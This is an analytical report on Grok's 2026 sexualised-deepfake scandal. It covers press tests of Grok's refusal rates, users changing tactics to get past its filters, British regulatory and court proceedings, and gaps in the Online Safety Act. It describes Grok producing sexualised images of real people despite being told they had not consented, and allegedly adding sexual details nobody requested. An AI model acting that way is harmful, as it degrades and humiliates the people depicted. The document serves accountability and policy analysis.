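After 14 January the Grok account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still produced pictures of them in some other revealing outfits. In April NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported that the number of sexualised deepfakes on X seemed to have fallen significantly since January. Its reporters still found dozens of Grok-made deepfakes of real women, posted over the previous month by the Grok account or Grok's users. None of the women were naked and none seemed to be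 under age, and many were pop stars or actors.

NBC's count of dozens of images in a month isn't comparable with the January estimate of millions in nine days. NBC's reporters searched X by hand and reported what they found, whereas the January researchers collected images in bulk and estimated a total. Experts consulted by NBC warned that X is difficult to search for such pictures. The fall was large, but these sources don't provide enough information to calculate a percentage. The paywall has also made checking harder. The Internet Watch Foundation told NBC that its analysts cannot search for criminal material behind it and do not know what Grok's users are making now.

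Most of the images NBC found had disappeared from X by the day after NBC contacted xAI. X said that it strictly prohibits such deepfakes and that xAI watches for attempts at evasion and updates its models often. Users had kept changing their tactics to get around the filters, which is normal for such systems. X therefore has to keep maintaining the restriction, and could let it lapse.

### Tests of standalone Grok and private requests

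Reporters could still easily make revealing pictures with Grok outside its public account. On the evening of the announcement, Peters's colleagues at The Verge used a free account on the Grok app to make revealing pictures of a person in a bikini. Soon afterwards, WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* reported that the Grok website had removed the clothing from two pictures of men in tests in Britain and the United States, also with free accounts. In Britain, the app asked for a year of birth before doing the same. Bouchaud, who also ran tests, told WIRED that the website could produce nudity "in ways that Grok on X cannot".

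Those reporters made only a handful of attempts and did not say how often Grok refused. Reuters ran a larger test. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and claimed that the people had not consented. Grok produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts (82 per cent) from 14 to 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person.

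Reuters tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok produced the pictures in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67 per cent. This may be an improvement, but with so few attempts, a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing. Reuters could not tell whether the model, the policy or chance was responsible. The rival chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests from Reuters every time, so a chatbot can evidently be made to refuse them.

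These tests have limits. The people in the photographs had in fact agreed to take part, so Reuters was measuring whether Grok would refuse, not how much abuse actually occurred. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any, so some of the pictures might fall outside the legal definition of an intimate image. The Independent contrasts the results with the much quieter public account but does not specify whether the reporters used the standalone app, the website or the private tab on X. If any used the tab in Britain, the geoblock was failing there too.

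Even so, the results contradict Starmer's claim in a newsletter post of 15 February that Grok could no longer make such images. A Reuters reporter in London told Grok that a male colleague was shy, had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent, but Grok still produced pictures of him in a bikini. Reuters published its findings in early February, before Starmer's post. In March xAI argued at a court hearing in the Netherlands that it could not stop all abuse of its tools.

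A larger study, by AI Forensics, is harder to interpret. It analysed 2,000 conversations between users and Grok on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). The article does not give the exact share or say how many of the pictures were of real people. Much of the material could have been fictional pornography, which X had not promised to stop. When Euronews, which published the article, asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, Grok refused. Its answer included the claim that xAI had put "legal compliance and safety" first, which is not evidence of xAI's motives, but the refusal shows that results varied with who asked and how.

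The most recent test of Grok's output is from June 2026. For WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026), reporters opened hundreds of public links on the Grok website and found that dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some of them photorealistic, of several celebrities and US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The links carried no dates, so some of the material could have been made before January, although people had shared some of it on X only days earlier. These figures also can't establish how often Grok produces such material, because it does not seem to make people's creations public by default. After WIRED contacted the companies, the material it had found was no longer available. Ajder told WIRED that Grok had still not reached the standard of other mainstream tools. In the same month, Canada's privacy commissioner reported seeing no evidence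 so far that the new restrictions were effective, in preliminary findings on xAI.

By September attention had moved from Grok to what users themselves post on X. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, a Hungarian report on investigations by the New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, said that X had tightened its restrictions on Grok but that material showing the sexual abuse of children was still on the network. In its November lawsuit, Virginia alleges that X's statements in January were "false, deceptive or misleading", in part because people could still use the standalone Grok app and website to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent.

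## What regulators and courts have found since

By early December 2026, no British regulator or court had ruled on whether X or xAI broke the law over Grok's pictures. Ofcom was still investigating X. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, was investigating both companies. Jess Asato, the Labour MP suing xAI, had received the company's written defence, but the High Court had not decided her claim.

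### Ofcom's case up to the spring

On 15 January, Ofcom welcomed X's restrictions but said it still wanted answers about "what went wrong and what's being done to fix it". X's announcement covered only the fix. To find out what had gone wrong in December, Ofcom needed evidence that X held, such as its risk assessments and records of how quickly it had removed pictures.

The following week Ofcom began sending X legally binding information requests, which a company must answer accurately, completely and on time or risk a fine. On 3 February Ofcom warned that such investigations typically take months and said it would not give a running commentary. It also said it could not investigate xAI over illegal images made with standalone Grok, because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. It was still considering a narrower case against xAI over whether standalone Grok had proper age checks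 to keep children away from pornography.

In February, Ofcom said in response to a freedom of information request that it had not sent either company a notice of contravention over AI-generated intimate images (*Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*).

On 17 February, the day after Starmer said he had won, Ofcom announced that it would run its own tests of X and Grok. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, calls this a "behavioural audit". *Transparency notice* (2023), which Ofcom updates whenever it plans such research, gives the details. During February and March, Ofcom's researchers would use X, and Grok on X, through Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, and record how the functions worked.

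The audit could show Ofcom how Grok behaved on X under the new restrictions, but not how it had behaved in December. X could also have known about the testing, because Ofcom had announced the audit publicly. The audit did not cover standalone Grok, where reporters had found it easiest to make revealing pictures. When Ofcom next gave a full account of the case, in October, it did not report how Grok had performed.

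Two other disputes between Ofcom and X in 2026 are easy to confuse with this one. In May, Ofcom accepted promises from X about illegal hate and terrorist content. *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Ofcom confirmed the same day that these were unrelated to the Grok investigation. In the autumn, X, Meta and TikTok lost a court challenge to Ofcom's demands for data about how they moderate content. According to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*, the court ruled that the companies had not shown that the demands were disproportionately burdensome. Nothing published connects those demands to Grok, but X's willingness to challenge them in court gives Ofcom a reason to prepare the Grok case carefully.

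### What Ofcom decided in October

Ofcom's investigation originally covered two groups of duties. The first concerned illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. The second concerned children in the UK who might see legal but harmful material on X, above all pornography. On 14 October, Ofcom announced that it was setting the second group aside for the time being.

Ofcom found that, only under specific conditions, accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could still see pornography that was supposed to be behind an age gate. It said this was "not directly related" to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation. When Ofcom raised the problem, X immediately changed its system so that the age gate worked consistently.

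Ofcom then stopped examining whether X had met its duties to assess the risks to children, protect them from harmful content, and handle reports and complaints about such content. It made no findings either way on these duties and can return to them if new information emerges.

Ofcom set aside the duties about what children can see on X, but kept investigating those most relevant to the Grok pictures, which concern illegal content and how X handles users' reports and complaints about it. Sexual images of children are illegal content, so they remain part of the investigation.

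Ofcom said it narrowed the case so that it could proceed "in a timely and efficient way". This is plausible, since Ofcom now has fewer breaches to prove and X has fewer to contest. But X also benefited, because fixing the age gate quickly ended Ofcom's scrutiny of the gap, at least for now, without a penalty or a ruling on whether the gap had been unlawful.

The cause of this change is much better documented than the cause of X's January restrictions. Ofcom says that X changed its age checks in response to Ofcom's concerns. Ofcom has an interest in saying so, but it was a party to the exchange. Nobody in a similar position has said publicly that X restricted Grok in January because of British threats. The regulator also got the age checks changed without any public threat from a minister.

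In October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken any of the remaining duties, so it was not yet ready to issue a provisional notice of contravention. It said it aimed to publish another update "later this year". By 2 December it had published no further update and announced no provisional notice or fine.

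The case was then 324 days old, a month older than the First Time Videos case had been when Ofcom issued its provisional notice. X's case involves more duties and far more evidence, so the longer wait is not surprising. The delay is weak evidence about the likely result, because Ofcom may have too much material to get through quickly or may be unsure whether X broke the law. Even if Ofcom issued a provisional notice before the end of December, a final decision would almost certainly not come before 2027.

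### The Information Commissioner's investigation

The ICO urgently asked X and xAI for information in early January and opened formal investigations into both on 3 February. Unlike Ofcom, it can investigate how standalone Grok makes such images, because data protection law covers creating an image as well as sharing it.

That law is mainly the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. It covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person, and calls this "processing". A photograph of a recognisable woman is personal data. If a user uploads it and Grok produces a version of her in a bikini, Grok has processed her data, even if the user never shows the picture to anybody. The ICO therefore does not need to show that other people could see the result.

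Data protection law requires the organisation responsible to use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and to build protections into its systems from the start. The ICO (2026) said it would examine the companies' legal grounds for using people's data, their technical design choices and the safeguards they applied to Grok. Making manipulated images of real people counts as high-risk processing, which requires "appropriate safeguards". A company could therefore break the law by releasing an image tool with poor safeguards, regardless of what its users posted.

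This covers much of what X's January announcement left out, including pictures of real people that users make privately in the standalone app. It probably does not cover sexual pictures of invented people, because they don't show anyone whose data the company could have misused.

The ICO can order an organisation to change its practices and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Four per cent of X and xAI's combined 2025 revenue would be about $128 million (£96 million), two-fifths of the maximum Ofcom could fine on the same revenue.

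The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, called the ICO's investigation "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path", but so far it has not been faster. When the ICO opened the case, it had not decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach, and it said it would not comment further while it investigated. The case was still under way eight months later, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. As with Ofcom, the companies would be able to respond before any final decision.

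In 2025 the ICO chose 11 AI developers to supervise, partly according to how likely they were to break the rules and how much of the British market they had. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. Stan reports that the ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, because of the formal investigation. This left the company at the centre of the Grok affair as the only one of the 11 without an agreed set of improvements. Poireault (2026) reported in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that the ICO was also monitoring whether the other ten kept their promises.

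### Jess Asato's lawsuit

Asato criticised Grok publicly on 6 January, writing that using AI to strip women without their consent was sexual assault. From around 11 January, people began asking Grok for sexualised images of her, and the paywall already in place did not protect her.

According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), one generated video used a television interview Asato had given as the basis for a scene of a group of men assaulting her. She told Sky News that seeing the images was "Scary. Demeaning. Humiliating."

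She filed her claim against xAI at the High Court in London on 3 June, and a fuller version in July. Computer Weekly called it the first claim in English law against the generation of deepfakes. The claim has two legal bases.

The first is misuse of private information, a civil wrong that judges have developed in cases about the press. A court asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy and, if so, whether somebody else's right to free expression outweighs it. The second is data protection law, which the ICO is also applying. Asato argues that xAI had no lawful basis for using her data in this way and failed to build in protections. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* points out that the court will have to use privacy and data protection law to decide the much broader question of how far AI developers are liable for what their products generate.

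Asato's case depends heavily on choices xAI made before any user made a request. Her lawyers allege that xAI used Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, to tell it that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and that it should "assume good intent". They also allege that xAI weakened earlier safety filters, and that Grok added details no user had requested to the assault video, such as men pulling up her clothing. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

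She is asking for damages and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully. She also wants an order requiring xAI to delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" so Grok cannot make more of them or train on her data.

xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, denied liability in a defence dated 29 October. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) sets out its main arguments. The company said it had removed the images that broke its own terms of use, including a video that showed somebody drugging Asato with chloroform. It had left others online. It argued that reasonable people would see that those were "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so she had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, one of its arguments was that it "did not determine the content of the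 relevant users' prompts".

The privacy argument is weaker because a fake picture can do harm even if nobody believes it. Asato complains that people used the pictures to humiliate and silence her, which they could do even if every viewer knew the pictures were fake. Parliament took a similar view when it made creating fake intimate images a crime, because a picture can look enough like a photograph to count without fooling anyone. But the High Court does not have to apply that criminal test to a privacy claim. Asato's lawyers also cite the new offence, although it was not yet in force when people made the January pictures.

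The argument about prompts puts the blame on users, as X did in January. In July xAI also sued a man in the United States, alleging that he had used Grok to make CSAM. Asato is suing over how xAI designed and instructed Grok. Users did choose to ask for pictures of her, but if Grok added sexual details that nobody had asked for, the company cannot blame the users for those. Asato said in November that xAI "wants to have it both ways". By her account, the company admits that it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls, yet claims to be a neutral bystander.

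The court's eventual decision on who controlled the use of Asato's data could also affect the ICO's case, because X and xAI could make the same argument about users there.

### Starmer's second claim of victory

Starmer said "We won that" in June while supporting Asato's lawsuit. Vibe 107.6 reported that he was "really pleased that we took Grok on a few months ago" and "100% behind" her action.

These statements are compatible if Starmer meant that X had changed Grok in January and that Asato deserved compensation for what had happened before. They are harder to reconcile with his newsletter post of 15 February, in which he wrote that Grok could no longer make non-consensual images. Asato wants a court order to stop Grok making images of her, and xAI is contesting it. She would need the order much less if the government had already made sure that Grok could not make them.

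### Four meanings of "won"

Starmer has never said what he meant by winning. He could mean that X changed its product, that fewer people were harmed, that a regulator or court found a company had broken the law, or that the victims got redress.

X changed the Grok account, probably only partly because of British threats. The evidence does not support the same claim for standalone Grok.

Harm has probably fallen, since the Grok account posts far fewer sexualised pictures. But some of the abuse may have moved to private use, which nobody outside the company can count.

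Nobody has yet won a legal victory in Britain. Ofcom and the ICO have made no findings about Grok, and either could still decide that the companies complied with the law. The only court ban on record is in the Netherlands, where an Amsterdam court ruled against xAI in March over Grok's image tools, according to JURIST, but its order applies in that country.

xAI says it has taken down some of the images of Asato, though it did so under its own terms of use and denies owing her anything. If she wins, the order she seeks would protect only her. Other women could rely on the judgment as a precedent, but they would have to bring their own claims. Fines from Ofcom or the ICO would not compensate them, because that money goes to the state.

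## Why the law reached Grok on X but not chatbots in general

On 3 February 2026, Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok, although it was investigating X over pictures from the same chatbot. The difference comes from a few definitions in the Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in October 2023.

The Act's definitions must cover both the service, meaning the website or app, and the particular content, because most of the duties concern only certain kinds of content. People often overlook the second requirement in arguments about chatbots. A company can run a regulated service and still have no duty to stop its chatbot making an illegal picture there.

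### The three ways in

X comes under the *Online Safety Act 2023* as a user-to-user service, which section 3 defines as any internet service through which one user may encounter something that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows this, even if nobody has used the function yet and however small a part of the service it is. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) gives the example of an app with a group chat, which is a user-to-user service if several people can use a chatbot together there. Ofcom wrote the letter after an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot died, and after users of a chatbot platform made chatbots that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British girls who had died.

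Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content is user-generated if a user generated, uploaded or shared it and another user may encounter it through the service. This includes content that a user makes with "software or an automated tool", so an AI-generated picture has the same status on X as any other post.

A search service is, or includes, a search engine. Section 229 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a search engine as something that lets a person search more than one website or database, so the search box on a shop's website does not count. In its letter, Ofcom describes a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice sites and patient forums, and concludes that this is a search service. The duties on search services concern "search content", which section 57 defines as whatever a user may encounter in or through search results.

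Part 5 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* deals with pornography. Sections 79 to 81 cover services on which the provider publishes or displays pornographic pictures, video or audio. Section 79 expressly includes pornography that an automated tool generates from a user's prompt, even if only that user can see it. Text alone does not count, so Part 5 does not cover a chatbot that writes unillustrated erotic stories.

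In each case the service also needs a link with the UK, such as a significant number of British users. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* adds that a service that fits more than one category must meet the requirements of each.

The illegal content duties apply only to user-to-user and search services. Providers under Part 5 have to keep children away from their pornography and record how they do so.

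A chatbot falls outside the *Online Safety Act 2023* if it talks only with its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. Ofcom set out these conditions in December 2025, a few weeks before the Grok affair. Parliament passed further legislation on AI in the spring of 2026, but the definition of a regulated service in section 4 of the Act had not changed by 21 July.

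### The same picture from five services

Suppose that in March 2026 a man in Leeds uploads an ordinary photograph of a colleague and asks a chatbot for a realistic picture of her in her underwear, knowing she has not agreed to it. He commits a crime whichever service he uses, because requesting such an image without consent has been an offence since 6 February, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. But the company's legal duties depend on the service.

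| Where he asks | Duties on the provider | Do the illegal content duties cover this picture? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | User-to-user duties, including those on illegal content | Yes, on Ofcom's reading | Whether a picture posted by the provider's own bot is user-generated |
| Standalone Grok | Age checks for pornography; possibly search or user-to-user duties too | Not if it stays private, on Ofcom's reading | Whether a sharing function changes the answer |
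| Chatbot with web search | Search duties, including those on illegal content | Probably not | What counts as a search result, and who controls the search engine |
| Companion app with no sharing | None, or age checks if it can make pornographic images | No | Whether its pictures are pornographic |
| Pornographic image generator | Age checks and records | No, unless it also has a sharing function | Whether a gallery or similar feature adds user-to-user duties |

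Even the Grok account, which looks like the easiest case because its pictures appear in public threads, may fall outside the duties. Section 55 treats a bot as a user only if neither the provider nor anyone acting on its behalf controls it. In *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), the law firm Winston Taylor concludes that whatever a provider's own account posts is not user-generated content. If X controls the Grok account, or xAI runs it for X, then X could argue that the pictures were its own content and that the duties did not apply to them.

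That would be an odd result, because X would have fewer duties over pictures from its own bot than over pictures that strangers uploaded. The man also arguably generated the picture himself, using Grok as his tool, since he chose the photograph and wrote the request. Under section 236, user-generated content keeps that status when a tool supplied by the provider displays it. And once somebody reposts the picture, a user has certainly shared it. Ofcom's reading is probably right, but X has grounds to contest it.

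Jess Asato's lawsuit against xAI raises a similar question under different laws. xAI argues that the pictures are the users' work, but the more that is true, the harder it is for X to deny that they are user-generated. If the High Court instead accepted Asato's argument that the company rewrote the requests and published the results itself, that could help her, but it could also help X argue against Ofcom that the pictures are not user-generated.

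The gap also exists inside X. If the man uses the private Grok tab instead of the public account, he is still on a user-to-user service, but no other user can see the picture until he posts it, so until then it is hard to call it user-generated content under section 55. X still cannot ignore the tab, because Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists a duty to manage the risk that people will use the service to commit priority offences, which include sharing an intimate image without consent. The tab adds to that risk because a user can make such a picture there and post it to a public feed in one more step.

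### Sharing from standalone Grok and companion apps

Standalone Grok may allow more sharing than is usually described. In June, WIRED's reporters opened public links that showed what other people had made on the Grok website. Under section 227, a person can be a user of a service without registering, so a stranger who opens such a link is probably a user of the website. If one user can make a picture there and send another user a link to it, the website seems to meet the test in section 3.

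Ofcom's statement of 3 February is less clear about whether that would cover every picture made on the website. Its main text puts a chatbot's images in scope if they "can be shared with other users of the chatbot". A note at the end describes user-generated content more narrowly, as content "shared by users with each other". Under the broader wording, a share button would bring every picture the chatbot makes into scope, even those nobody shares.

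The narrower wording fits the Act better. Under section 3, a service can be user-to-user whether or not anyone actually shares anything on it, but section 55 has no such rule for content. A picture counts under section 55 only if another user may encounter it, which nobody can if the man keeps it to himself. Public links might therefore give Ofcom a case over what people share through the Grok website, but probably not over what they make there in private.

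Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, raise the same problem. On Replika, a user talks to an AI girlfriend and meets no other users. Winston Taylor compares it to a single-player game and concludes that it is not a user-to-user service. Girlfriend GPT seems to be one, because it lets people share the characters they create.

Ofcom's 2024 letter goes further, treating everything a user-made chatbot produces as user-generated content once other people can use that chatbot. Rei-Anderson, who teaches law at Edinburgh Napier University, calls this reading "questionable" in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026), a guest post for CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. Section 55 requires that other users may encounter the content itself, and although they can meet the character, they cannot see what it tells one person in a private chat. Rei-Anderson also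 finds the letter notably broader than Ofcom's statement of February 2026.

One Ofcom investigation could clarify how the law applies to companion apps. In January, Ofcom opened a case against Novi, which runs the AI companion chatbot Joi.com, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom probes AI companion chatbot over age checks*. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) reports that the case concerns sections 12 and 36, which belong to the part of the Act on user-to-user and search services. Ofcom therefore presumably thinks Joi.com does more than hold private conversations. But the case is about whether children can reach pornography there, so it may never settle who is responsible for an illegal picture an adult requests.

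### Why the search and pornography rules did not fill the gap

Many chatbots search the web; Rei-Anderson names ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. A chatbot that does this can be a search service even if its users never interact with each other. Its provider must then assess the risk of illegal content under section 26 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. That would seem to give Ofcom a way to deal with illegal pictures from most of the big chatbots.

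The search rules in the *Online Safety Act 2023* do not cover a picture that a chatbot makes from a user's photograph, because the picture is not a search result. Section 57 limits search results to content that reaches the user "by operation of the search engine" in response to a search request. A user who supplies a photograph is not asking the chatbot to find anything, and an image model makes the new picture. Ofcom reached the same conclusion on 3 February, when it said that pictures a chatbot creates without searching the internet are "not generally in scope".

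The answer is less obvious if the chatbot does search. Suppose the man types only his colleague's name, and the chatbot finds her photograph on her employer's website before altering it. Section 57 allows a search request in any form, including text, images and speech, and Winston Taylor notes that search results do not have to be copies of what somebody else has published. On that view, the altered picture might count as a search result. Rei-Anderson thinks the duties would extend at most to what the chatbot found, and perhaps not even to that, because the chatbot, rather than the user, made the search. The provider would then have no duties about the altered picture and, at most, would have duties about the harmless original.

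Who controls the search engine also matters. Under section 229, a service does not "include" a search engine controlled by someone who does not control the rest of the service. A chatbot company that sends its users' questions to another firm's search engine might therefore not be running a search service. Winston Taylor regards this as one of the most complex open questions about chatbots. But the company's argument could fail, because section 226 counts generating responses as part of a search engine's operations, and the chatbot company may control that part.

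Officials differed in how confidently they described the Act's coverage of chatbots. Mark Bunting of Ofcom said in November 2025 that its approach to chatbots such as ChatGPT was "case by case", according to Figueiredo (2025). The next day a minister told the Commons that chatbots involving "live search and user-to-user engagement" were in scope and that the government was reviewing the Act's coverage, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*. They could both be right, because the minister was talking about which services the Act covers, and a service can be in scope even when much of what its chatbot produces is not.

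The pornography rules fail for a different reason. They cover private conversations, and a company cannot escape them by blaming the person who wrote the prompt, because for these services section 226 treats the provider of a content-generating tool as controlling its output. Rei-Anderson thinks the rules certainly apply to Grok, whose terms allow pornography.

But the main duty in section 81 is to use age checks that are "highly effective" at identifying children. If the man in Leeds proves that he is 40, the provider has done what Part 5 requires, whether or not the woman in the picture consented and even though his request was a crime. Katten reports that Ofcom had already fined an AI "nudification" site for inadequate age checks. With proper checks, the site would have avoided that fine even if it had kept making nude images of women for adult customers.

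Part 5 also does not cover some illegal pictures. Under section 236, a picture is pornographic only if it is reasonable to assume that it was produced "solely or principally for the ...". An intimate image does not have to meet that test. If the man wants the picture of his colleague in her underwear to humiliate her at work, it may be illegal without being pornographic. A companion app that makes only such pictures, for one user at a time, could be outside all three categories.

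This is why Ofcom could consider a case against xAI over age checks but not over the illegal images themselves.

### Whether the gap is a loophole

When the UK Government announced its plans for chatbots in February, it promised to "shut a legal loophole". The law firm Lewis Silkin had already used the word for a different gap in English law, which punished people for sharing fake intimate images but not for making them. The new offence closed that gap. It lets police pursue the man in Leeds, but it does not oblige a chatbot company to refuse his request. The government now wanted to impose that obligation.

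Rei-Anderson objects that calling this a loophole "risks understating the problem". A loophole is usually a case that lawmakers meant to cover but missed through a drafting error. Rei-Anderson argues that the Act was designed to limit the spread of illegal and harmful content, so it was never meant to cover a machine that produces such content for one person. Adding chatbots to the list of regulated services without changing the duties may therefore do little good.

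The definitions mostly support this. Section 55 requires a second user, and section 57 requires a search. The duties follow the same pattern. A provider assessing risk on a user-to-user service must consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content may spread, and "taking down" content means removing it from the service or permanently hiding it there. Taking down a picture is little use when a chatbot has delivered it to one person within seconds and he has saved it to his phone.

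Section 79 is even harder to explain as an oversight. In 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for nearly a year, Parliament wrote a rule for content that a tool generates from a prompt and shows to one user, and applied it only to pornography. The Act's drafters had evidently thought about private conversations with a machine, though they may not have foreseen how easily a general chatbot would make illegal pictures of real people.

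The same section also counts against Rei-Anderson. Part 5 applies even to a picture that only one user can see, so the Act as a whole cannot be only about content spreading from person to person. Parliament was willing to regulate what a company's tool shows to a single customer when it thought the risk justified it. The illegal content duties depend on the word "encounter", which only means to read, view, hear or otherwise experience something, and one person can do that alone. A duty to prevent people from encountering illegal pictures would make sense for a private chatbot, whose provider could comply by stopping it from producing them.

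Some of the results also look like a loophole, whatever Parliament intended. Possessing a sexual image of a child is illegal, even if the image was made by AI. Yet a provider's duty to prevent such an image can depend on whether its app has a group chat, which is hard to explain as a deliberate choice.

So ministers have a reasonable word for the law's effect, but Rei-Anderson explains its cause better, and the cause determines what a repair has to change. In notes to its press release, the government promised a power over chatbots "not currently in scope" of the Act. Read literally, that would leave out a chatbot already in scope because it searches the web, even though the Act probably does not cover the pictures it makes. To close the gap, the law has to change which content the duties cover as well as which services. The power Parliament eventually passed does refer to illegal AI-generated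 content, according to Winston Taylor.

Even then, the meaning of "illegal" is a problem. A provider has to treat content as illegal only if there are reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, which for many offences includes someone's state of mind. Under section 59, a bot's output can amount to an offence, but as Winston Taylor points out, the Act does not settle whose intention counts. This hardly matters for the picture from Leeds, because the man knew what he was asking for and that his colleague had not agreed. But if a chatbot threatens its user unprompted, perhaps nobody intended the threat, and the provider could argue that the output was not illegal.

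## Does the Grok case justify a rule for every chatbot?

Starmer went from Grok to "all AI bots" in two sentences without explaining why one led to the other. The government never set out a full argument either, but it would need roughly these steps:

1. Grok caused serious harm, of a kind that British law treats as a crime.
2. Other chatbots could cause the same harm.
3. The existing law does not make their providers prevent it.
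4. Pressure on one company at a time is too slow, or works only when a case gets a lot of publicity.
5. A rule for all providers would prevent enough harm to be worth its cost.

If all five steps are true, one rule should bind every chatbot provider. People usually leave out the last step, but without it the other four show only that a problem exists.

The Grok case is good evidence that a chatbot can do serious harm and that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots unevenly. It is mixed evidence on whether putting pressure on individual companies works. It cannot show how other chatbots behave or what a general rule would cost.

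### The harm Grok did

Few people dispute that Grok did harm. Estimates suggest it produced millions of sexualised pictures in under two weeks. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that Grok also produced Nazi and Islamic State material, which the group describes as illegal.

The evidence that Grok has made criminal images of children is thinner. The Internet Watch Foundation's (2026) report on AI-generated abuse material describes 16 pictures that an offender posted on a dark web forum in January and claimed to have made with Grok's image generator. Three met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), in the least severe of the three British categories, and analysts considered eight others exploitative. The foundation could not verify that Grok had made any of them. The foundation also found that users of such forums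 were mostly reluctant to use Grok, because making CSAM on a major public platform could get them arrested.

Grok was unusual because it posted its pictures directly on a social network. Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) cites industry watchdogs who say Grok brought this kind of abuse from obscure parts of the internet onto a mainstream platform. ChatGPT does not automatically post its pictures under the victim's own photograph. Much of the harm came from attaching an image editor to a social network, and the Act already applied to the social network.

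### Whether other chatbots undress people

The most direct comparison is the Reuters test in January, in which Grok complied with 74 of 98 requests, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama complied with none. The rivals usually added a warning about consent, according to The Independent. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases where it did not comply. In some of the others, it returned an error message, did not answer or generated an image of a different person.

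The Independent does not report how many requests each rival received. A rival that received all 98 and refused them all would probably comply with fewer than about 3 per cent of such requests. If it refused all of only ten requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as a quarter.

A month earlier, WIRED had got a different result, which Mwende (2025) summarises in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* for the Kenyan newspaper The Star. In limited tests, basic prompts in plain English were enough to make Gemini and ChatGPT turn photographs of fully clothed women into bikini deepfakes. Reddit users were also exchanging advice on how to do this with Gemini. One posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another user made the image.

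Both results could be right. The Reuters reporters mentioned the lack of consent, which gave the chatbots an obvious reason to refuse. They may refuse less often when a user doesn't mention consent. Google and OpenAI may also have tightened their filters during the uproar over Grok. WIRED's tests show that the rivals could make such pictures, but not how often they did.

OpenAI told WIRED that during 2025 it had loosened some restrictions on showing adult bodies in non-sexual situations. Its rules still prohibited altering another person's likeness without consent, and it said it banned accounts that made explicit deepfakes. The loosening helps the case for a general rule even if ChatGPT currently refuses every such request, because OpenAI chose its own restrictions and can loosen them again. The January tests are almost a year old, and companies have replaced many of their models since then.

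On this evidence, Grok was an outlier among the big chatbots. Its rivals could make similar pictures, but Grok made them much more readily and posted millions of them publicly.

The closest parallel is with specialised "nudification" sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten of the leading sites in October 2025, and found that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for such tools on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September. These figures are not comparable with the counts for Grok, because they don't measure the number of pictures made. But they show that this kind of abuse was already a sizeable business before Grok made it free and public.

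A rule for chatbots might do little about that business, because many of these tools take a photograph and return a nude version without any conversation. *BODYBENCH* (2026) explains that many use "inpainting", in which an image model redraws the body and keeps the face and background. The government was planning a separate ban on these tools.

The same study tested whether people could protect their photographs by altering them slightly to disrupt the model. These defences stopped working as the area the attacker chose to redraw moved away from the area they were designed for. People therefore can't rely on protecting their own pictures, which is a reason to regulate the companies that supply the tools. However, some abusers run open-source software themselves, which leaves no chatbot provider to regulate.

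### Other illegal and dangerous material

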